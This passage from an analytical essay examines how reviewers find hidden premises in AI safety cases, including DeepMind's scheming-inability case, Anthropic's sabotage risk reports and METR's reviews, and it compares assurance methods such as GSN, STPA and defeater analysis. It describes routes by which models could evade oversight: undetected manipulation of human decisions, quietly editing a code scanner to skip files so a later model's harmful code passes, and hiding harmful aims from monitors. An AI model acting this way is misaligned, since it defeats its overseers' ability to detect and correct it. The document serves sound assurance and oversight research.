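The remaining counter-case gives five reasons to doubt that DeepMind can rely on human oversight, and adds that this oversight may change over time.

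The simplest objection is that DeepMind doesn't describe the oversight. The reviewers found no account of who reviews the model's work, who can approve or block it, how quickly they can step in, or how to shut the model down. The case also doesn't establish what tasks the model will do, what tools it will have, or how many copies will run at once. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

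Anyone can check this objection by reading the case, without taking a view on what AI systems might do. It is also the easiest objection to answer, because DeepMind presumably knows who reviews its code. DeepMind could publish a description of that review, or show one to trusted reviewers in confidence. The omission is a good reason to reject the argument as written, but it isn't evidence that DeepMind's oversight is poor.

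The second ground is that history contradicts DeepMind's claim about people. The reviewers give three examples:

- Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through its faulty release in 2012.
- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A source that the reviewers cite puts the cost to the British economy at up to £2.3 billion.
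- In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on the unauthorised positions of a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, who had hidden them with fictitious trades.

Knight Capital's loss would not count as severe harm by the reviewers' own standard. DeepMind hadn't defined the term, so the reviewers set the financial threshold at $1 billion, more than twice what the firm lost.

CrowdStrike's faulty update caused harm severe enough to pass the threshold. The employees responsible worked under ordinary oversight and hid nothing, so the case contradicts the claim in DeepMind's diagram. It doesn't contradict the narrower claim that oversight stops most saboteurs, because the harm was accidental.

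The accident still matters to an argument about sabotage, because a saboteur could try to get a harmful change accepted that looks like an ordinary mistake. The saboteur wouldn't need to escape detection afterwards if the damage was already done. However, one accident doesn't show that somebody could cause another at will. A company may release thousands of harmless changes for each disaster, and a saboteur whose early attempts fail may be caught.

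The Société Générale case fits DeepMind's argument most closely, because Kerviel acted deliberately and concealed his actions. The reviewers count it as a failure of oversight that didn't require top human-level stealth. DeepMind could reply that a trader who deceived his bank on that scale was among the most skilled. Neither side could settle this, because DeepMind didn't define "top human-level" precisely.

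The relevance of the accidents also depends on what DeepMind meant to claim. Its text mostly discusses harm through scheming, but the top claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. The reviewers understood that DeepMind made the claim broad on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, oversight has to stop the model's mistakes as well as its scheming, and the CrowdStrike outage is a direct counterexample.

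The third ground is that AI systems are harder to oversee than employees. They can work faster and on a larger scale, and produce more than people can realistically read. DeepMind had raised several of these doubts itself. The reviewers added that copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they may all fail in the same way. Ten copies of an agent writing code for a payment service might put the same fault in ten places, which is less likely with ten engineers because they probably have different blind spots.

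These differences weaken the comparison, but others favour the overseer. A company can record everything an agent does and cut it off from any system, which few employees would accept. Shared weights can also help, since a bad action by one copy gives the company a reason to stop every copy. Whether oversight of AI is weaker on balance depends on the arrangements DeepMind left out.

The fourth ground is a prediction that companies will oversee AI less closely than the argument assumes. Close review costs money and slows work down. The number of reviewers is unlikely to grow as fast as AI's output, and people check less as they come to trust a system. He and colleagues found a fall in human review that fits this prediction. But it happened at another company, so it is only a reason for DeepMind to measure its own review.

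The fifth ground is that human overseers make predictable mistakes. They trust automation too much, tire of alerts, work under time pressure and misunderstand what an agent has access to. The agent may also manipulate them. The reviewers cite DeepMind's own test of "decision sabotage" and report that models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

That range describes models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse. It also comes from a test the reviewers elsewhere call weak evidence about stealth, because persuasive skill, speed, poor oversight or a hurried user could explain the results. This matters less to an argument about oversight, because a manager's bad decision counts against oversight even if time pressure caused it.

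However, the payment company can't use the percentage to estimate how many defects its engineers would miss, because taking a model's advice on a decision is a different task from looking for a fault in code. To estimate the model's influence, an author would also need to know how often people make the same bad decision without it.

On stability, the reviewers added that AI may help to build the systems that oversee AI. Suppose a model maintains the software that scans DeepMind's code for security problems, and makes a small edit that causes the scanner to skip certain files. Nothing goes wrong for months. Then a more capable model puts harmful code in those files, and the scanner misses it. The reviewers rated the plausibility of this kind of route to harm as low to moderate, and rising.

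Goal Structuring Notation bans loops, but the ban might not exclude this one, because it passes through the company's software. To detect it, an author would have to record who wrote and maintained each tool that produces evidence for the safety case.

The five grounds support the reviewers' conclusion that DeepMind hadn't established its oversight premise, and the missing description and missing evidence are enough on their own. The grounds don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm at DeepMind, and the reviewers don't claim that they do.

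### What DeepMind can say in reply

DeepMind made this criticism possible by publishing its argument and releasing its tests. The reviewers called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying AI models. Under Assurance 2.0, DeepMind's list of unanswered doubts makes the case incomplete, but it would be wrong to prefer a company that had the same doubts and did not disclose them.

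The claim in the text of the case is also narrower than the one in the box at the top of its diagram. In the text, DeepMind described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, and limited the case to internal deployment and to immediate successors within four months.

DeepMind may never have meant the case to justify a decision. It describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. But it cited the case in the model card published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it reported that the model had not reached the level that triggers an alert. The reviewers found this evidence of DeepMind's intent ambiguous and judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision.

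That standard is severe for a research paper, since researchers can reasonably publish the outline of an argument and list the parts that need more work. The oversight claim is no better supported for appearing in a research paper, but a researcher could leave it open for others to investigate, while a company about to deploy a model should gather evidence or restrict what the model may do.

The reviewers' complaint about residual risk is harder to answer. DeepMind considered its doubts important but expected the case to hold in the near future. It didn't estimate the risk from those doubts or explain why that risk was acceptable. If DeepMind had a good reason to accept the risk, such as the model having access to very little, it could have written that reason next to each doubt.

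### Rebuilding the case for RobotCorp

Two members of the review team, Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, later helped rework DeepMind's argument to apply it to a fictional company, RobotCorp. The work by Barrett and colleagues shows what the reviewers' objections mean in practice, but it isn't an independent check on them.

RobotCorp wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, so its engineers first tried to reuse DeepMind's case as a ready-made component. They couldn't, because the case assumed oversight inside DeepMind's own offices, which a customer can't buy along with the model. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's "inability" case was arguably a control case, one that depends on safeguards around the model. The earlier team had the same doubt but didn't have time to pursue it.

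RobotCorp also sets a different acceptable level of harm, with limits of $10 million in losses, no deaths and at most one casualty. Its top claim is that the chance of exceeding these limits over three months is below 1 in 10,000. The engineers allot half of this chance to malicious people, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. They admit that they haven't derived the 1 in 10,000 target from anything.

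The testable claim that replaced the withdrawn oversight assumption has to hold against an opponent imagined by Barrett and colleagues. This opponent writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the codebase and the review process, and can spread an attack over many changes, but can't alter the systems that check the code.

The claim doesn't require a person to outwit the agent. Different tools check every change, and another control looks for changes that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The robots also have physical limits that the agent's code can't override, in case bad code gets through.

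The team sorted 10 doubts about oversight by how the new design affected them. The team cancelled four because the case no longer assumes that human reviewers can beat the agent. These included the concerns that the agent could write better code than any reviewer and produce more than reviewers could read.

That goes slightly too far. The draft still requires two people to review every safety-relevant change, at first without seeing the agent's explanation. If the number of those changes grows tenfold, the reviewers will again run short of time. The draft also acknowledges that a well-disguised fault could get past both of them, and relies on the automated tools to catch it. RobotCorp's argument depends on fewer people noticing fewer problems, but it still includes a premise about human review that needs to be tested.

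In its list of defeaters, the team marks the possibility that AI acts faster than oversight can respond as "acknowledged, unresolved" and rates it as highly severe. Elsewhere the team answers this concern for code. The agent's work can't enter the product until it has passed the checks, so the agent gains nothing by being fast. If RobotCorp discovers scheming later, it suspends the agent and removes everything the agent has contributed since the last verified version.

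This answer works only where the company can delay an action. Even for code, a fault found after merge stays in the build until someone removes it. RobotCorp's agent might also alter a contract or act directly on the company's finance systems, where money can leave an account before anyone reads the log. The draft only outlines its claims about these risks. To close the defeater, RobotCorp would need a check that can block each such action before it happens, or evidence that the agent can't perform it.

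The rebuilt case doesn't justify deployment, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. The case now addresses whether RobotCorp should invest in building the controls and collecting evidence. The paper also recommends that AI developers tell customers which assumptions a safety claim depends on and what customers must do to keep it true. A coding agent's developer who followed this advice would have to state whether the customer's engineers are supposed to read the agent's changes.

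Barrett and colleagues expect arguments from inability to become unusable for the most capable models. They cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face as a sign of growing stealth and situational awareness. If they are right, safety cases will depend more on controls, and their authors will have more reason to specify what people do in those controls.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

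Anthropic (2025) made a looser argument in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model. The report defines sabotage as autonomous, misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, based on the model's limited capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security that the company called "incomplete but nontrivial".

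Anthropic added that substantially weakening any one of these four could substantially increase the risk. This makes clear that the safety argument depends on monitoring, which Anthropic considers imperfect. For each of nine routes to catastrophe, the report also estimates how much reassurance comes from the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour. DeepMind's diagram had no comparable way to show where oversight mattered most.

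Anthropic was also clearer about its report's purpose. It explained that its safety policy did not yet depend on the report, because Opus 4 hadn't reached the capability level that would require one.

Some reliance on people is still easy to miss. Anthropic argues that if Opus 4 attempted complicated sabotage, it would fail visibly often enough for the company to notice a pattern. That requires somebody to look at the failures, or at the output of software that looks for them. Otherwise, even clumsy sabotage could continue. The argument also works best for plans with many steps. Anthropic says its evidence is less reassuring about harm from a single action, and the CrowdStrike outage came from a single bad release.

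METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report with far more access than DeepMind's reviewers had. It read unredacted drafts and internal documents, and interviewed Anthropic employees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist that METR used near the start to confirm assumptions it expected the argument to depend on. Such a checklist can expose an unstated premise because the company has to answer questions that its own document may not address.

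METR also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors. It agreed that the risk was low, but thought some of Anthropic's conclusions about the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that simple reasoning about a bad aim might never appear in the text the model writes as it works, so even a careful human or automated reviewer could miss the aim.

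METR also recommended that Anthropic identify the critical evidence, so that readers would know what would change the conclusion if it proved wrong. This is nearly the same as the negation test. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. But METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so other readers have to trust METR's judgement of them.

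The exchange continued with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on it, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public report to be revised to resemble the later one. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. DeepMind's reviewers had wanted this kind of repeated exchange, in which the developer can supply what is missing before outsiders give their verdict.

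Even a thorough review may not hold for stronger models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), about another Anthropic risk report, applies to Opus 4.6 and less capable models but not to the company's Claude Mythos Preview. A company that switches to a stronger model needs to check again whether its monitors and employees can keep up, even if the people and procedures are the same.

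METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. An assessor working with companies this way can ask who uses an agent, what it may do without approval and who can stop it.

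## How well the techniques find hidden premises

DeepMind's outside reviewers found serious gaps in its oversight claim, but they had noted many of the problems before they applied any method. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* therefore can't show how much Assurance 2.0 added to careful reading, especially as no second team did the same review without it. The payment company faces the same uncertainty when it chooses a technique. An attentive engineer with no special training might have noticed that the safety case never mentions H, the premise that two engineers read every change and can block it.

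### What a fair test would involve

A technique works if reviewers who use it find more of the unstated premises an argument really needs than comparable reviewers who don't. To test this, a researcher could delete ten necessary premises from a complete safety case and randomly assign reviewers to two groups. One group would learn the technique. The other would get the same amount of time and be told to look for anything missing, since extra time alone might improve results.

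The researcher would have to count false alarms as well as hits. If a reviewer reports 20 missing premises and six are among the ten that the researcher deleted, the reviewer has found 60% of the deleted premises, but only 30% of the reported premises match a deletion. Independent judges would then apply the negation test to the other 14, because some could be real gaps that the researcher had overlooked.

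Such a trial would need many reviewers. If 30% of reviewers would notice that H was missing without the technique and 60% would notice with it, the researcher would need about 42 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The trial would also cover only premises that the researcher had thought of deleting.

### STPA compared with other hazard analyses

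*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis (FTA). In FMEA, analysts start with each component and work out how it could fail. In FTA, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

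Twenty-one students worked in three randomly assigned groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and the collision-avoidance device TCAS. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. After each analysis, the group agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

| Method | Average share of all reported requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
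|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The differences in output and time were both statistically significant. STPA took about 23% longer than FMEA, but its share of the requirements was about 36% larger, so the extra time probably doesn't explain the whole difference in output. The groups using STPA also came close to the two-hour limit and might have found more with more time.

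Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", but they had no verified list of correct requirements. They divided the number of requirements each method produced by the total reported by all groups. The three averages add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement found by two methods counted twice. A group could therefore score higher by listing more requirements, including useless ones. There were also only three lists for each method.

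In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods against a benchmark analysis, which let them count false alarms. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false-alarm rate. However, each method had only one analyst, and the one who used STPA may have been the best of the four.

Case studies give similar results, with some reservations. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* describes two comparisons for autonomous ships in which STPA covered the most important hazards. A study of mobile robots concluded that STPA was preferable to the alternative but still recommended using both, and a study of automatic braking found strengths and weaknesses in all four methods tested. Salmon, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, lists the lack of evidence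 on reliability and validity as a long-standing problem with systems methods of this kind.

Neither Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nor McCormack and colleagues set out to count hidden premises. A requirement for train-door software also differs from a claim that engineers read code carefully. The payment company has some reason to expect more findings from STPA than from FMEA or FTA, but these studies don't show whether H would be one of them.

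### Twenty problems that earlier safety cases missed

*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that when BlackBerry QNX switched to eliminative argumentation in 2018, it found more than 20 problems that its GSN safety cases from six earlier years had missed. Some were trivial, but others would take time to fix, so the company sent its certification body 13 requests, each admitting a departure from the standard and setting out a plan to correct it.

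One of the problems concerned human review. QNX programmers who submit a code change for review must also publish the results of an automated check of the code. For the earlier safety cases, the company had asked whether people followed this rule. The programmers said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported their answer. In 2018 the company asked whether anyone could think of a time when someone hadn't followed it. Some programmers explained that when a reviewer asked for revisions, the author didn't always publish new results with the revised code.

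The earlier safety cases had therefore relied on an unstated premise much like H, that reviewers had up-to-date results for the code they approved. The programmers had been uneasy about this for some time but hadn't thought it serious enough to report.

This is good evidence that the wording of a question matters. It is weaker evidence for eliminative argumentation as a whole, because a company that uses GSN can ask its engineers the same question. The comparison also favours the newer method, because it counts only problems that the older methods had missed. Hobbs doesn't report how many problems the earlier safety cases had uncovered, and nobody knows how many the newer method missed. Hobbs accepts that ordinary audits could have found all the examples in the paper, although they hadn't.

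Switching to eliminative argumentation also saved QNX the work of preparing a separate statistical argument to convince its own engineers.

*Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to evidence that will arrive later. The person writing the safety argument states in advance how much confidence each combination of evidence would justify. In one example, code inspection and tests together give moderate confidence that a sorting program has no defect, and a formal proof would raise that confidence. The payment company could similarly write that a timing study gives moderate confidence that its engineers have enough time, and that six months of trials with planted defects would give high confidence.

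Diemert and colleagues also apply the idea to part of a safety case for air traffic control. These examples show how to write such an argument, but they don't show that writing one helps people find more doubts. The sorting example even relies on the inspection records without addressing how carefully anyone read the code.

### Defeaters written by language models

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2024), Viger, Murphy and colleagues used AI to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. The safety cases' developers confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. The researchers reported few significant hallucinations.

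That makes about 43 useful defeaters out of 171, or one in four. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take just over 14 hours, or about 20 minutes for each useful one. This could be a good use of time, given that the two safety cases have more than 800 elements between them. But the hit rate doesn't measure how many real doubts the model failed to raise.

*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) includes the text of one of the collider defeaters, which is that the argument relies entirely on one monitoring system to detect a loss of beam and assumes that this system always gives a timely warning. A similar objection to G3, the claim that defective changes are caught before release, would expose H.

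Rohlinger and colleagues also examined how far two safety experts agreed about the defeaters. The experts had scored each one from 0 to 2 on whether it explained what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. For the cruise control, their scores for "why" matched on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. The usual measure of agreement between two raters, Cohen's kappa, corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

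κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

About 57% of the scores would have matched by chance, given how often each expert used each score, so kappa is slightly below zero. Across both safety cases and all three questions, it ranged from −0.024 to 0.442, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is a harsh measure for the "why" scores because both experts gave most defeaters top marks. Still, a different panel might easily have confirmed more or less than 25% of the defeaters.

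To get more consistent ratings, Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to predict the scores. They report an average F1 score of 0.84 out of 1, where F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. But they trained the software on defeaters that the two experts had scored alike, which were probably easier to judge. A defeater can also score high without being important. For example, "Unless the two engineers work in different buildings" is specific but makes no difference to G3.

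Models may also look for the wrong kind of problem. Rohlinger and colleagues cite Graydon's observation that this line of work has redefined defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which are different from flaws in reasoning. A model reading the payment case might list many software bugs and power cuts without questioning the step from the old review record to today's changes. The 171 defeaters date from 2024, and current models may well write better ones, but somebody would still have to decide which ones matter.

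### Defeater Cards

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording each doubt. Some of the same team had earlier used language models to look for defeaters, with what Rohlinger and colleagues describe as preliminary success. For the cards, they drew 16 criteria from 46 papers, which included work on documenting AI systems and software design. The card has an opening block of reference details and then six questions. The payment company might fill one in for the doubt that its engineers lack time:

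| Part of the card | What it records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reference details | Identifier, label, type, version, date and status | UC1, logical, version 1, open |
| What? | The claim or evidence in doubt, a description, and where the doubt came from | The step from the review record to G3; an engineer raised it after a busy week |
| Why? | The reasons for the doubt, its assumptions and its severity | A careful reading takes about 15 minutes; high severity |
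| Who? | The people and tools involved, and their expertise | Two engineers who review payment code; no automated tools |
| When? | What triggers the doubt, how often, and at what stage | Any week in which the agent averages more than 60 changes a day |
| Where? | The part of the system and the conditions of use | Human review of changes to the payment service |
| How? | Monitoring, remedies, their limits and the remaining risk | Cap the agent's daily changes; reading times can't prove attention |

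The "When?" entry is the most useful one for H, because it works like one of Leveson's signposts.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems of their own choosing, a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and a set of DNA molecules that carry out a computation. They published 12 more cards covering seven systems. The drone's safety case relied on the assumption that combining several sensors makes the drone more reliable at spotting obstacles. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can make the errors worse. For the molecules, the cards recorded assumptions about reaction speeds that were implicit in the original argument.

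These examples suggest that filling in a card can expose a hidden premise, but the people who designed the form also filled it in, and they leave user studies to future work. A completed card can also contain a gap. The drone's card mentions both glare and radar clutter, but its remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too near the sun, which should help only with the glare. The card at least puts the cause and the remedy on one page, where a reviewer can compare them.

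The team recommends cards first for systems that change often and that one team develops and another maintains. The payment company's system changes often, and whoever changes the agent's permissions next year may never have seen the original safety case.

### Comparing the techniques on H

| Technique | What it finds readily | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSN | The gap between "caught while two engineers read every change" and "caught" | H itself, if a reader who knows the old process fills in the gap without noticing | Writing out each step, and keeping the evidence for each goal current |
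| Eliminative argumentation | Conditions that H leaves out, such as enough time to read, or faults in the agent's code that are harder to spot | Any doubt that nobody thinks of | Investigating every doubt, of which the payment company has seven |
| STPA | The absence of anyone who can block a merge after the change in permissions | The growth to 400 changes, if the analyst doesn't repeat the fourth step; informal checks that nobody has recorded | Drawing the control structure, checking 32 combinations and tracing their causes |

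This comparison uses an invented example in which H is known from the start. It can show which questions each technique leads people to ask, but not how often they would answer them well.

The techniques are most useful together because they fail for different reasons. The payment company could begin with the control structure to find out who can stop a merge. It could then look for undercutting defeaters to find out what might prevent that person from noticing a fault, and record the resulting premises as GSN goals. If it had only an afternoon, I'd start with QNX's question

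A thorough outside review takes far more work. The DeepMind review took about four person-months, and the team thought that with closer contact it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before continuing. A company that wants such a review should therefore have a description of its human oversight ready on the first day.

### Authors who expect the system to be safe

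Hobbs argues that GSN encourages confirmation bias because its users set out to find an argument that the system is safe. The evidence cited is an earlier paper by Hobbs, and the criticism concerns the 2011 version of the notation, which predates the dialectic extension for drawing challenges on the diagram. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that confirmation bias is a concern for any traditional assurance case, because people have to judge the evidence, assumptions and reasoning.

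Proponents of eliminative argumentation reply that the same bias can be useful, because an engineer asked to show that the system is unsafe will look for evidence that it is. This reply is persuasive about raising doubts but less so about resolving them, because the engineer's employer still wants the certificate. DeepMind's reviewers also set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy, but they had no product to release. The payment company could ask an engineer from another department to decide whether each doubt has been resolved.

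### Lists that are too short or too long

*Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* concedes that eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will find every relevant defeater. Diemert and colleagues note that listing the doubts replaces the question of whether the claims support the conclusion with the question of whether the list is complete, which needs another argument. They answer it by explaining why experienced people using a systematic method would probably have found the important doubts, and they report the rest as residual doubt.

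Asking more people can also help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a related method of risk assessment against an expert analysis. Individual participants did poorly, but the results improved significantly when the researchers pooled their answers. DeepMind's reviewers recommend that each person work alone before the group meets, so that the first speaker doesn't determine what everyone else considers. Pooling would help the payment company less if it asked only engineers who had worked under the same two-reader rule for years.

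Pooling also makes the list longer. A manager can easily read seven doubts, but could easily miss "nobody reads the changes any more" as number 112 of 171. Gohar and colleagues would have the author rate how severe and how likely each doubt is. They admit that authors could still misclassify doubts or concentrate on minor ones to make the case look strong, which they call "defeater hacking". The company can partly check the ratings with the negation test, by supposing that each doubt is true and asking whether G1, its claim that the agent won't cause a serious outage, still has support. Any doubt that would leave G1 without support belongs at the top of the list, however unlikely its author thinks it is.

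### Safety cases that become a formality

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, crashed in Afghanistan. In his 2009 review of the accident, Charles Haddon-Cave blamed the attitude of the people behind the aircraft's safety case. Everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. Diemert and colleagues quote his conclusion that the safety case became essentially a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise".

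The belief that a system is "safe anyway" is a hidden premise about the whole system, and people who hold it have little reason to look for others. Six months without a serious outage could likewise leave the payment company's engineers with little reason to look. They could then draw every GSN box, close every defeater and fill in every STPA table without expecting to learn anything. Gohar and colleagues warn similarly about defeater analysis, and suggest completeness criteria and third-party assessment.

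Defenders of safety cases don't claim that the document alone can prevent this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says that a safety case builds understanding only in an organisation that uses it for that purpose, and advises reviewers to look for evidence of this. One piece of evidence would be a decision that changed because of the analysis. QNX's 13 requests to its certification body are a good example, since the company had to admit to problems that its auditors had not found.
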